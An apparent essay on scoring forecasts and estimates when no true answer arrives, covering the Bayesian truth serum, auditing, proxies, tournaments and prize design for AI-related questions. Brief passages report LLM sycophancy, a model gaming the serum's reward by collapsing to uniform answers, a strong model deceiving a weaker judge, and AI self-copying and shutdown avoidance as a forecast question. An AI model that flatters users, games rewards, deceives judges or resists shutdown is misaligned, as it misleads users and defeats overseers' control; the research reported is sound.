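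The art questions are the closest to a Fermi estimate, since respondents placed each work in one of four price ranges, from under $1,000 to over $1 million. Respondents know that expensive works are rare, so they lean towards low prices, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes was enough to call a work expensive. The rule could help in the same way if most respondents to a question about AI research effort started from niplav's published mean of 1.7 million researcher-years.

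An organiser would need many questions to find out whether the rule was helping. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies in which individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. With 30 respondents and 50 questions, the rule beat a majority vote by a statistically significant margin in only 40% of the simulated studies.

Respondents can also try to manipulate the rule. If 22% say yes and the average prediction is 25%, the rule selects no. But if everyone who said yes predicts 1% instead, the average falls to about 20% and the rule selects yes. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to their Bayesian truth serum scores. That deters one person in a large group, who would lose 0.49 on her prediction score and hardly move the average. It does not deter the whole 22% from acting together, because each of them would gain 0.71 on the information score,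 which is more than the loss.

The rule may have less bias to correct when the respondents are language models. *Beyond Majority Voting (2025)* found that it did no better than a majority vote among models, and attributed this to models being less prone than people to the systematic biases that the rule exploits. But the test used questions with known answers, and models may well share a bias about how many people worked on AI in 1980.

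### Does the serum make people more honest?

The first tests used questions on which researchers could catch a lie. Weaver and Prelec (2013) gave people a list of items, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. The serum penalised claims to recognise the invented items.

In the best-known application, Prelec and two colleagues emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States and asked which of ten questionable research practices they had ever used. The 2,155 who responded were anonymous, so the researchers could not pay them directly. They promised to donate to a charity of each person's choice, and told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were according to the serum.

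In that group, 35.0% admitted to reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27.0% of the control group. 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group. Falsifying data was admitted by 1.7%, compared with 0.6%, but so few people admitted it that the difference could be chance. Only the first two differences passed the study's threshold for significance, which allowed for ten comparisons.

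Respondents also estimated how many of their colleagues had used each practice, and how many of those would admit it. The first guess is one estimate of the true rate, and dividing the share who admitted the practice by the second guess gives another. If 2% admit to something and people think one in ten offenders would admit it, the estimate is 20%. Combining these two estimates with the admission rate put the share who had falsified data at 9%, about five times the share who admitted it, so the final figure depends heavily on people's guesses about their colleagues.

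The researchers assumed that more admissions meant more honesty. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) could instead measure honesty against chance. They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. If everyone were honest, about 50% of the reported flips would be tails. The control group reported 43% tails and the serum group 47%, so the serum removed a little more than half of the apparent lying. People also reported dice rolls more honestly under the serum. Raising the control group's pay to match the serum group's did not increase honesty.

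The formula may have contributed little to the improvement. People can't learn anything about other people's flips from their own flip of a fair coin, so the reasoning for why honesty should earn a higher score doesn't apply. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of an algorithm that detects lies could explain the improvement. In the dice experiment, they showed some people the information score for each option as they chose, and these people did not do significantly better than those who had only heard that a score existed.

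### Two tests that found no benefit

Two registered reports have tested the serum on opinions, and neither found that it worked. A registered report is a study whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers collect any data.

Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether an effect Schoenegger had found earlier came from the scoring, the extra money or having to predict other people's answers. They divided 706 people into four groups. One received flat pay, one could win a bonus for "quality" answers, one made predictions with no bonus, and one had the full serum. Everyone used a seven-point scale to rate seven statements on subjects such as torture, determinism and moral responsibility.

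The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-pay group's on any of the seven statements, though one came very close, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. The average difference was about a quarter smaller than in the earlier study. The prediction task alone changed the answers to one statement, which is weak evidence that thinking about other people's opinions affects one's own. Because the serum had almost no effect, the study could not show much about which part of it produces an effect. Schoenegger and Verheyen also note that they could have missed small effects. People may have had little reason to lie about determinism.

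Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, tested the serum on statements that people might not want to admit they agree with, such as that some groups are inferior to others. They expected the serum to increase agreement among their 877 participants, but agreement decreased. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 23.1 and 22.9 in the two serum groups and 25.0 in the control group. One serum group received part of its bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers would really pay, but this made no difference.

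Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew an algorithm was examining their answers may have given the ones they thought the researchers wanted. They also suggest that some of the socially acceptable answers may have been honest. Without true answers to check against, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Neville and Williams conclude that their results cast "serious doubt" on the serum as a tool for psychological surveys.

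These experiments mostly concern lying, but an organiser who asks for estimates in researcher-years has more reason to worry about lazy respondents. The best evidence on effort comes from Neville and Williams's timings. Only one of the two serum groups took longer than the control group over the first half of the survey, and the difference over the whole survey was not significant.

### Training a language model with the serum

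The serum worked better on a language model than it had in either registered report. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. They asked a small model true-or-false questions in which the user also stated an opinion. The model answered each question 64 times, each time also predicting the percentage of people who would say "true". The serum scored the 64 responses against one another, and training made the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The researchers never told the model which answers were correct.

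Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when a user stated an opinion. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy when a user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

The prediction score was essential. When Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model on the information score alone, it learned to give the same answer to every question. Its answers became uniform before its predictions adjusted, so the repeated answer was more common than predicted and earned a reward. Another model collapsed in the same way even with the full score. They ran each version only once, so some of the differences may be luck.

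A model in training gets feedback on hundreds of questions, so it can learn what the formula rewards without understanding the formula, whereas a contest entrant gets one attempt. The gain in accuracy also depended on the model already knowing most of the answers, because the serum rewarded it for saying what it believed. On a question like the number of researcher-years, the model might have no good belief to report.

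*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision (2026)* applies a related idea to evaluating models. It scores an answer by how much that answer helps predict other models' answers. The method is meant to stop a strong model from deceiving a weaker judge.

### From yes or no to a number

QURI could not have used the serum in its Fermi contest, because each entrant chose a different question. An organiser would have to put the same question to many people. In a small group, each person's own answer changes the shares that decide her score. Suppose ten people all predict that 5% will choose some unlikely answer. If only one of them chooses it, its share is 10% and she scores about 0.67 in total, while joining the others would score zero. In a group of 1,000, the same choice would give her an information score of −3.9. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the group size at which honesty becomes the best strategy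 depends on the common prior, so nobody can calculate it in practice.

The organiser also has to divide the possible totals into ranges. The table shows how 60 people might answer if, as before, 40% think the total is above 1 million and the average prediction of that share is 25%.

| Researcher-years | Chose it | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300,000 | 15% | 25% | −0.51 |
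| 300,000 to 1 million | 45% | 50% | −0.11 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 35% | 24% | 0.38 |
| Over 10 million | 5% | 1% | 1.61 |

The three people who chose the top range score more than four times as high as the 21 who chose the range below it. They may know something the others don't, or they may have misread the question. If one of them had answered differently, the other two would have scored 1.20. Scores for rare answers are unstable, and they would encourage people to give extreme answers. The surprisingly popular rule is also ambiguous here, because the top range exceeds its predicted share by the largest ratio, but the 1 million to 10 million range exceeds its own by the most percentage points.

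Ranges also discard information. niplav's 90% interval, from 150,000 to 5.4 million, spans three of the four rows, but niplav would have to choose one. Someone who thinks the total is 11 million would give the same answer as someone who thinks it is 100 million. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* warns that when extreme values are fairly likely, their probabilities are hard to elicit, and errors in those probabilities can have catastrophic consequences.

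Most respondents will not be able to follow the formula, and the researchers who ran these surveys did not expect them to. They told respondents that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and some added a link to the *Science* article. Frank and colleagues kept the calculation secret in case people exploited it. A public contest's organiser would probably have to publish the rules, and entrants would then notice how well rare answers score. Lehmann suggests that simple and intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and use.

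The group can be wrong even if everybody is honest. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their rule finds the best answer in light of the available evidence, and they recommend putting "given current evidence" into the question. The rule works on the Philadelphia question because some people know the capital, but nobody knows the number of researcher-years. The minority who say it is above 1 million might have read better sources, or they might all have read niplav's post. If 70% of respondents copy their answer from the same language model, and each assumes that only half the others will agree, the copied answer is surprisingly common and earns ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) = 0.34.

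### Versions for small groups and continuous answers

In 2012 Witkowski and Parkes published a robust version of the serum that works with as few as three people but allows only two possible answers. It moves one person's prediction up or down depending on a second person's answer, then scores the result against a third person's answer. The move is the same size in either direction and equals the distance from the prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

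In the earlier example, the evidence leads either 40% or 10% of people to yes. The first person's evidence pointed to no, and he predicts a 22% chance that the third person will say yes. The method changes that prediction to 44% if the second person says yes and to 0% if she says no. If her own evidence points to yes, she combines it with the first person's no and thinks there is a 32% chance that the third person will say yes, which is closer to 44% than to 0%. If her evidence points to no, she thinks the chance is 19%, which is closer to 0%. Honesty is therefore best in both cases, and she can't gain by making a rare answer look common. She also gets a separate score for her own prediction of the third person's answer.

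In 2013 Radanovic and Faltings extended this guarantee to questions with more than two answers, and a year later they proposed a version for continuous quantities. The later version penalises people who give nearly the same answer but make very different predictions about everyone else. Two people who started from the same beliefs and honestly estimate a total of about 1.5 million should make the same predictions about other people's answers. Someone who gives 1.5 million while privately believing 400,000 will probably make predictions that fit 400,000. But on a question about AI research, two honest people could easily agree on the total and disagree about what others think, because they started from different beliefs.

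In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiments, the robust version did not reduce the model's sycophancy. A simpler scheme did, by giving rarer answers higher scores without asking for predictions. They suspect that the reduction came from the extra reward for surprising answers, though they had tested only four schemes on one set of questions.

Choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2019, is easier to explain to participants. Each person answers the question and does a side task that the organiser can score, such as predicting what share of people will say yes. Her pay depends partly on her own score in the side task and partly on the average score of the others who gave the same answer. For example, a respondent who found evidence for yes might predict 34% and expect others who found it to do the same. She thinks 34% is a better prediction than the 22% she expects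 from people who answer no, so she expects to earn more by honestly answering yes.

The side task can also be a forecast of a future event, which gives the organiser a true answer to score against. For example, an organiser could ask entrants whether AI takeoff will take less than three years, and also ask them to forecast an AI company's revenue next year. This works only if people who disagree about takeoff also forecast different revenue. If both sides expect the same revenue, each person's pay is the same whichever takeoff answer she gives.

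## Can a later verdict or a nearby question stand in for the answer?

Choice-matching can use a forecast of next year's revenue to pay people for an opinion about takeoff. An organiser can use checkable answers more directly by promising that a researcher will investigate the question later and scoring entrants against her conclusion. The organiser can also ask a proxy question, whose answer will become known and is relevant to the quantity of interest. Many funders take a simpler approach and trust the people who did best on other questions.

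### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

Elizabeth Van Nostrand is an independent researcher who checks claims in books and publishes her findings. For one experiment she picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than the continent's did, which is the kind of claim no official source will ever settle.

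Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down how likely she thought it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted the probability she would give after researching the claim for about 45 minutes, and explained their reasoning in comments. The organisers paid them a base sum plus a bonus for improving on the group's average forecast, with more weight on important claims. A random draw picked eight of the ten claims for Van Nostrand to investigate in six hours. The forecasters did not know which eight, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

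The organisers gave Van Nostrand the sources and arguments from the forecasters' comments but removed the probabilities. She saw the forecasts only after reaching her own conclusions, which she did not change.

The 19 forecasters, most of whom the organisers knew through forecasting and effective altruism circles, predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well. Their average forecast scored about as well as giving 70% to an event that then happens, while her three-minute guesses scored about as badly as giving such an event 5%. A group of paid online workers did no better than her guesses, but they put in less effort and did not know whose conclusions they were predicting.

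The organisers estimated that asking all 19 forecasters about a claim cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might achieve much of it for far less money. Four people would cost about a quarter as much as Van Nostrand if cost is proportional to group size. But the first person to forecast on most claims was also one of the best, and two other people might do worse.

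The organisers called the project an exploration because they made several decisions as they went along. They added the online workers after the first results and doubled the forecasters' payments because the scoring was too harsh. Van Nostrand had read the forecasters' sources, so the forecasters could influence the verdict they were predicting. To test her consistency, she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. Her conclusions barely changed, but only a second researcher could have shown how much they depended on her.

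### Auditing a random tenth of the questions

An organiser saves much more by investigating fewer of the questions. Suppose a contest has 50 questions like niplav's, and a week of careful research on one costs $3,000. Investigating all of them would cost $150,000, while investigating five would cost $15,000. The organiser announces that a public random draw will pick the five after entries close, and multiplies the payments on those five by ten. An entrant who would have gained $20 on average by researching a question now has a 10% chance of gaining $200, which is worth the same to her if she cares only about her average payment.

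The organiser can also vary the chance of an audit by question. An important question could have a 20% chance of an audit and its payment multiplied by five, while a minor one could have a 5% chance and its payment multiplied by 20.

Auditing fewer questions makes the results depend more on luck. Suppose a careful entrant has a 70% chance of beating a careless one on any question. She wins the majority more than 99% of the time over 50 questions, but only 84% of the time over five.

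The question has to say whose verdict counts. For niplav's estimate it might be "What total will this historian report after 40 hours of research, using this definition of an AI researcher?" An entrant who believes the truth is 2 million but expects the historian to count only published authors and report 800,000 should then enter 800,000. The organiser can limit this gap by publishing the definition and the method in advance. They can also name several historians and pick one at random after entries close, so that entrants gain little from studying one person's habits.

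An audit works best where records exist but nobody has gone through them. Forty hours with conference lists and doctoral theses could produce a decent headcount for 1980, but 40 hours spent in 2026 researching takeoff speed would mostly produce another forecast. A market that settles on its last trader's forecast has a similar weakness, and its organiser doesn't control how much research that trader does.

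### Letting a panel decide what happened

For takeoff, the verdict has to come years later, from people who have seen what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question to be settled this way. In spring 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median expected year, if it happens, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

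The panel could do the same for takeoff by voting each year on whether AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and later 100%. The length of takeoff would be the time between the votes that accepted each milestone. But the panelists still could not see which tasks firms might have automated had they tried, so the result would measure when experts became convinced. If they were slow to accept the first milestone and quick to accept the second, takeoff would look shorter than it was.

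A single person can also give the verdict. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will be easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

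A forecast of how a panel will vote is easy to misread as the probability of an outcome. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

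### A proxy for AI speeding up AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether automating AI research would greatly accelerate AI progress. They turned this into a question about effective compute, which Davidson's takeoff model also uses. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

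METR defined the growth in effective compute from an earlier model to a later one as how many times more compute the earlier model would have needed to match the later one. The definition assumes that developers had the algorithms of the earlier model's time and about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

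The question describes a threefold acceleration, which would require far more than three times the usual annual growth. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown a millionfold over those six years. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

Eight experts, all with some experience forecasting AI, gave a median probability of 20%. Ten superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up.

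METR also asked people how certain results would change their estimates. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median probability of acceleration would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' would rise to 18%, which would remove most of the disagreement. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change their estimates little, because many already expected it by 2027. For example, a forecaster who gives acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure that AI will pass the test can't raise her estimate above 0.08 ÷ 0.9, or 8.9%, when it passes.

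The groups still disagreed widely about how acceleration would affect society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it did.

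The proxy leaves out the cause of the acceleration. Effective compute combines spending with better algorithms, so a surge of investment could resolve the question as "yes" without any help from AI. The question also has a single threshold, so it resolves "no" whether progress speeds up by 2.9 times or not at all. Measuring the growth would still require a later verdict, because METR's definition relies on an imagined panel of experts comparing the economic value of models. METR calls the results only suggestive, since 18 people took part and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

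### A proxy that resolves but measures the wrong thing

A proxy with a clear answer can still be a poor guide. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of AI publications. Across all the questions, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction, so an organiser who looked only at the combined result would have missed both errors.

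Prieto doubted that some of these questions had much to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the leading machines had none of the graphics chips that developers use to train AI. Others counted new papers over about six months, and conference deadlines may affect a count over that period more than growth in the field does.

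For niplav's estimate, an organiser might ask how many different people will publish an AI paper in 2027. This is a useful proxy because most of the researcher-years come from recent years, so an entrant who badly misjudges the number of authors has probably misjudged the total too. But the count would miss company researchers who don't publish, and people who use AI to write papers outside their own field could inflate it. The proxy also doesn't test what an entrant knows about the 1970s.

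### Searching for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for good proxies. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, began with a median 25% chance that AI would cause one by 2100. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.10%. Over eight weeks the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median ended at 20% and the skeptics' at 0.12%. Some of the concerned group's change came from events outside the project, such as policymakers' attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

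The participants looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates the most. In one worked example, a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and has found a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". If it does, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

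Such a question can be compared with an oracle who tells her whether the catastrophe will happen. Under the logarithmic rule, the oracle would improve her expected score by 0.562 and the question would improve it by 0.029, about 5% as much. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was worth at least 5% to 10% as much as an oracle.

One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and years without one would reassure the concerned group. But the participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, both common subjects of debate, turned out to be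 weak proxies for this disagreement.

Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted people would signal important news. The question has the same weakness as a panel's verdict, because the peers may be wrong together.

An organiser can use this method before spending money on a proxy question for takeoff, by asking a few people who expect a fast takeoff and a few who expect a slow one how each possible answer would change their estimates. If neither group would change its estimates, the proxy may still show who forecasts well, but it provides no evidence about takeoff.

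### What 38 resolved questions showed

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could score the forecasts made on them in 2022. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI achievements that later happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
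| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four may follow from language models improving faster than people expected. In that case the evidence is closer to one surprise than to four, and favours the experts by perhaps 2.5 to 1.

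Across all 38 questions, however, the experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, partly because both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual members of both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and the median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed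 by 0.18 standard deviations, so a funder would have gained far more accuracy from combining forecasts than from choosing the right group.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views about 2100 to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and found no clear difference between the quarters' estimates of long-term risk. Giving the accurate forecasters more weight would therefore barely change the group's estimate. Short-term skill may still help with long-term forecasts, but nobody can yet measure accuracy about 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether people who were right about 2024 are also right about 2030.

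Skill at predicting other people's answers may not help either. In the tournament, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on computer systems that could have experiences, compared the same skill with about 50 other answers. Only four correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The survey suggests that good predictors may simply have guessed who else was taking part.

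### Whose record on AI is any good?

Forecasters with good general records kept underestimating AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters had not. The review recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but describes extending track records to distant questions as an open problem.

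*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Experts did better but still underestimated the pace, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

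Todd also underestimated AI progress, forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes the error partly to expecting a return to the slower progress of the years before 2024, and reports making better forecasts after correcting it. The improvement is self-assessed, but it illustrates the chance to learn from errors that estimators lose when their questions never resolve.

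The same pattern appears in newer surveys of the institute's panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score almost as soon as the survey closed, by solving five of the 15 problems. With so few problems, each was worth nearly seven percentage points, so the benchmark is a fairly crude proxy for progress.

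A funder who wants an estimate about AI should therefore look for a forecaster with a good record on AI questions, and ask whether that forecaster did better than a trend line. Raising every forecast to correct for past underestimates would be too simple, because people overestimated computing power and publications in the same years that they underestimated benchmarks. The publication forecasts are the closer match for niplav's question.

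### AI forecasters with records of their own

Language models can now build track records much faster than people can. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which draws its questions from prediction markets and from economic and other data series. But the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to the use of this old human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute had acknowledged the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

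Metaculus compares people and bots on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so picking the best performers makes a large difference on questions of one kind.

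Those results come from questions that resolve within months and get plenty of recent news coverage. Estimating AI research effort since 1956 requires other skills, such as judging how many people the surviving records leave out. An organiser could test those skills more directly by asking people and models to estimate the size of other research fields that somebody has already counted. The counts should be obscure or unpublished, since a model could otherwise repeat a count from its training data instead of estimating.

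## How does the prize change what people submit?

An organiser who can score estimates still has to decide how the scores determine the prizes. Most contests pay only the best entry or the best few, which can undo the incentives created by a good scoring rule.

### Ten people who agree

Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has an 80% chance of happening. The one with the best Brier score wins $300, and a random draw breaks ties. If they all say 80%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one says 81% instead, she beats the other nine whenever the event happens, so she has an 80% chance of winning. Her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0001.

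The others can make the same calculation, so the forecasts climb. If all ten reach 100%, anyone who drops to 99% wins if the event doesn't happen, which doubles their chance of winning from 10% to 20%. One stable outcome is for eight people to say 100% and two to say 0%. Each person then has a 10% chance of winning (80% ÷ 8 or 20% ÷ 2), and nobody gains by switching. The average forecast is still 80%, but the winning forecast will be either 0% or 100%, and nobody believes either number.

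Real tournaments have more questions, and their forecasters disagree, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five numerical questions, 30 other entrants and prizes for the top three. One forecaster knew the exact distribution each answer would be drawn from. When she reported it honestly, she won a prize 13.46% of the time, not much more than the 10% or so she would win by luck. When she distorted two of her five forecasts, she won 17.3% of the time.

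In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the skilled and honest forecasters reached the top five less often than any other group. The most successful group changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Adding questions reduces the gain from distorting one forecast, which had mostly disappeared by about ten numerical questions.

Sempere and Lawsen also found a scoring formula that rewarded false reports even without a prize. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, weighted each person's Brier score by the share of a question's life that their forecast was in place, so early forecasts counted for more if the question closed early. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of closing with a "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise closes with a "no" after a year. A forecast in place for just the first two weeks counts in full if the answer is "yes", but for only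 2 weeks in 52 if it is "no". The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, instead of 10%.

The flaw can be fixed by weighting scores by how long the question was scheduled to stay open. Metaculus did this in 2021, and the private platform that superforecasters used also had a proper scoring rule. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw for years. It had raised the problem during the government-funded tournament in which it first competed, but other participants voted to keep the rule.

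Prizes for rank also give people a reason to withhold what they know. The organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, began requiring at least three comments from each participant after the first round drew little discussion. One of the site's top ten forecasters said they had commented less over time, especially when money was at stake, because "it's better for me not to share".

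Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. In the ten-person example, the organiser could start everyone at 10% and add a tenth of the gap between each person's score (1 minus their Brier score) and the average of the other nine. Saying 81% would lower the forecaster's chance from 10% to 9.999%. This rewards honesty, but only weakly, since even a forecaster who knew the event would happen, and said 100%, would have only a 10.4% chance. If the organiser makes the rewards steeper to encourage more work, forecasters again have a reason to exaggerate.

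### When no answer arrives to punish exaggeration

A forecaster who says 81% loses if the event doesn't happen, but on a question that can never be resolved, someone who exaggerates loses only if the judges doubt her estimate.

Suppose nine careful estimates of AI research effort would each get 7 out of 10 from any judge. A tenth entrant argues for a startling figure, which half of all judges would score 9 and the other half 2. Its average of 5.5 is the lowest in the contest, but it wins half the time if a single judge decides. If the organiser averages three independent judges, it wins only when all three like it, or one time in eight. Adding judges therefore reduces the advantage of a risky entry, somewhat as adding questions does in a forecasting tournament, as long as the judges' tastes differ. Three runs of the same language model would help much less, and a rubric that rewards surprise,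 like QURI's, makes startling figures more tempting.

### What the Future Fund offered for a changed mind

Nobody can observe the true chance of an AI catastrophe, but a funder knows its own estimate and can pay people to change it. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered the largest prizes of this kind. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) listed the probabilities behind the fund's grants and offered prizes for changing them. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as cheap AI that can replace human workers in any job.

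| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will ruin humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

An essay that became the standard reference or the standard critique could win $200,000 without changing the fund's probabilities. Those probabilities were the estimates of one team member, Nick Beckstead, and the fund's team judged the entries. The team did not promise to read every entry and expected people it trusted to point out the best ones. As a check, a panel of superforecasters would review some of the popular entries and could have the fund pay an entrant the team had wrongly passed over.

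These terms rewarded people for arguing for estimates far from the fund's own. Someone whose research supported 14% instead of 15% could win only a smaller prize. The fund conceded in its announcement that this might encourage people to hold different views, but it wanted information that would change its decisions. The payments also depended on what the persuaded person chose to report. The fund would owe the $500,000 if Beckstead moved from 15% to 7%, but not if he moved to 8%.

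Potential entrants complained that they didn't know what to argue against. Habryka, a commenter, started to write a case for higher risk but got stuck because he didn't know which of the fund's beliefs produced its figures. nostalgebraist pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review some of the reports that Beckstead relied on. Several had objected strongly, apparently without changing anyone's mind, and nostalgebraist wanted to know why before writing another objection. Davidson, who had written two of those reports, replied that he had answered every review, and that some of the critics objected to the precision of his estimates, not to whether they were too high or too low. Another commenter thought the three-month deadline suited people who already had a counterargument and would not give anyone else time to develop one.

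FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead told entrants they were very unlikely to be paid. The contest therefore never showed whether large prizes could change the fund's views, or whether the superforecasters would have overruled the fund.

### What Open Philanthropy's winners changed

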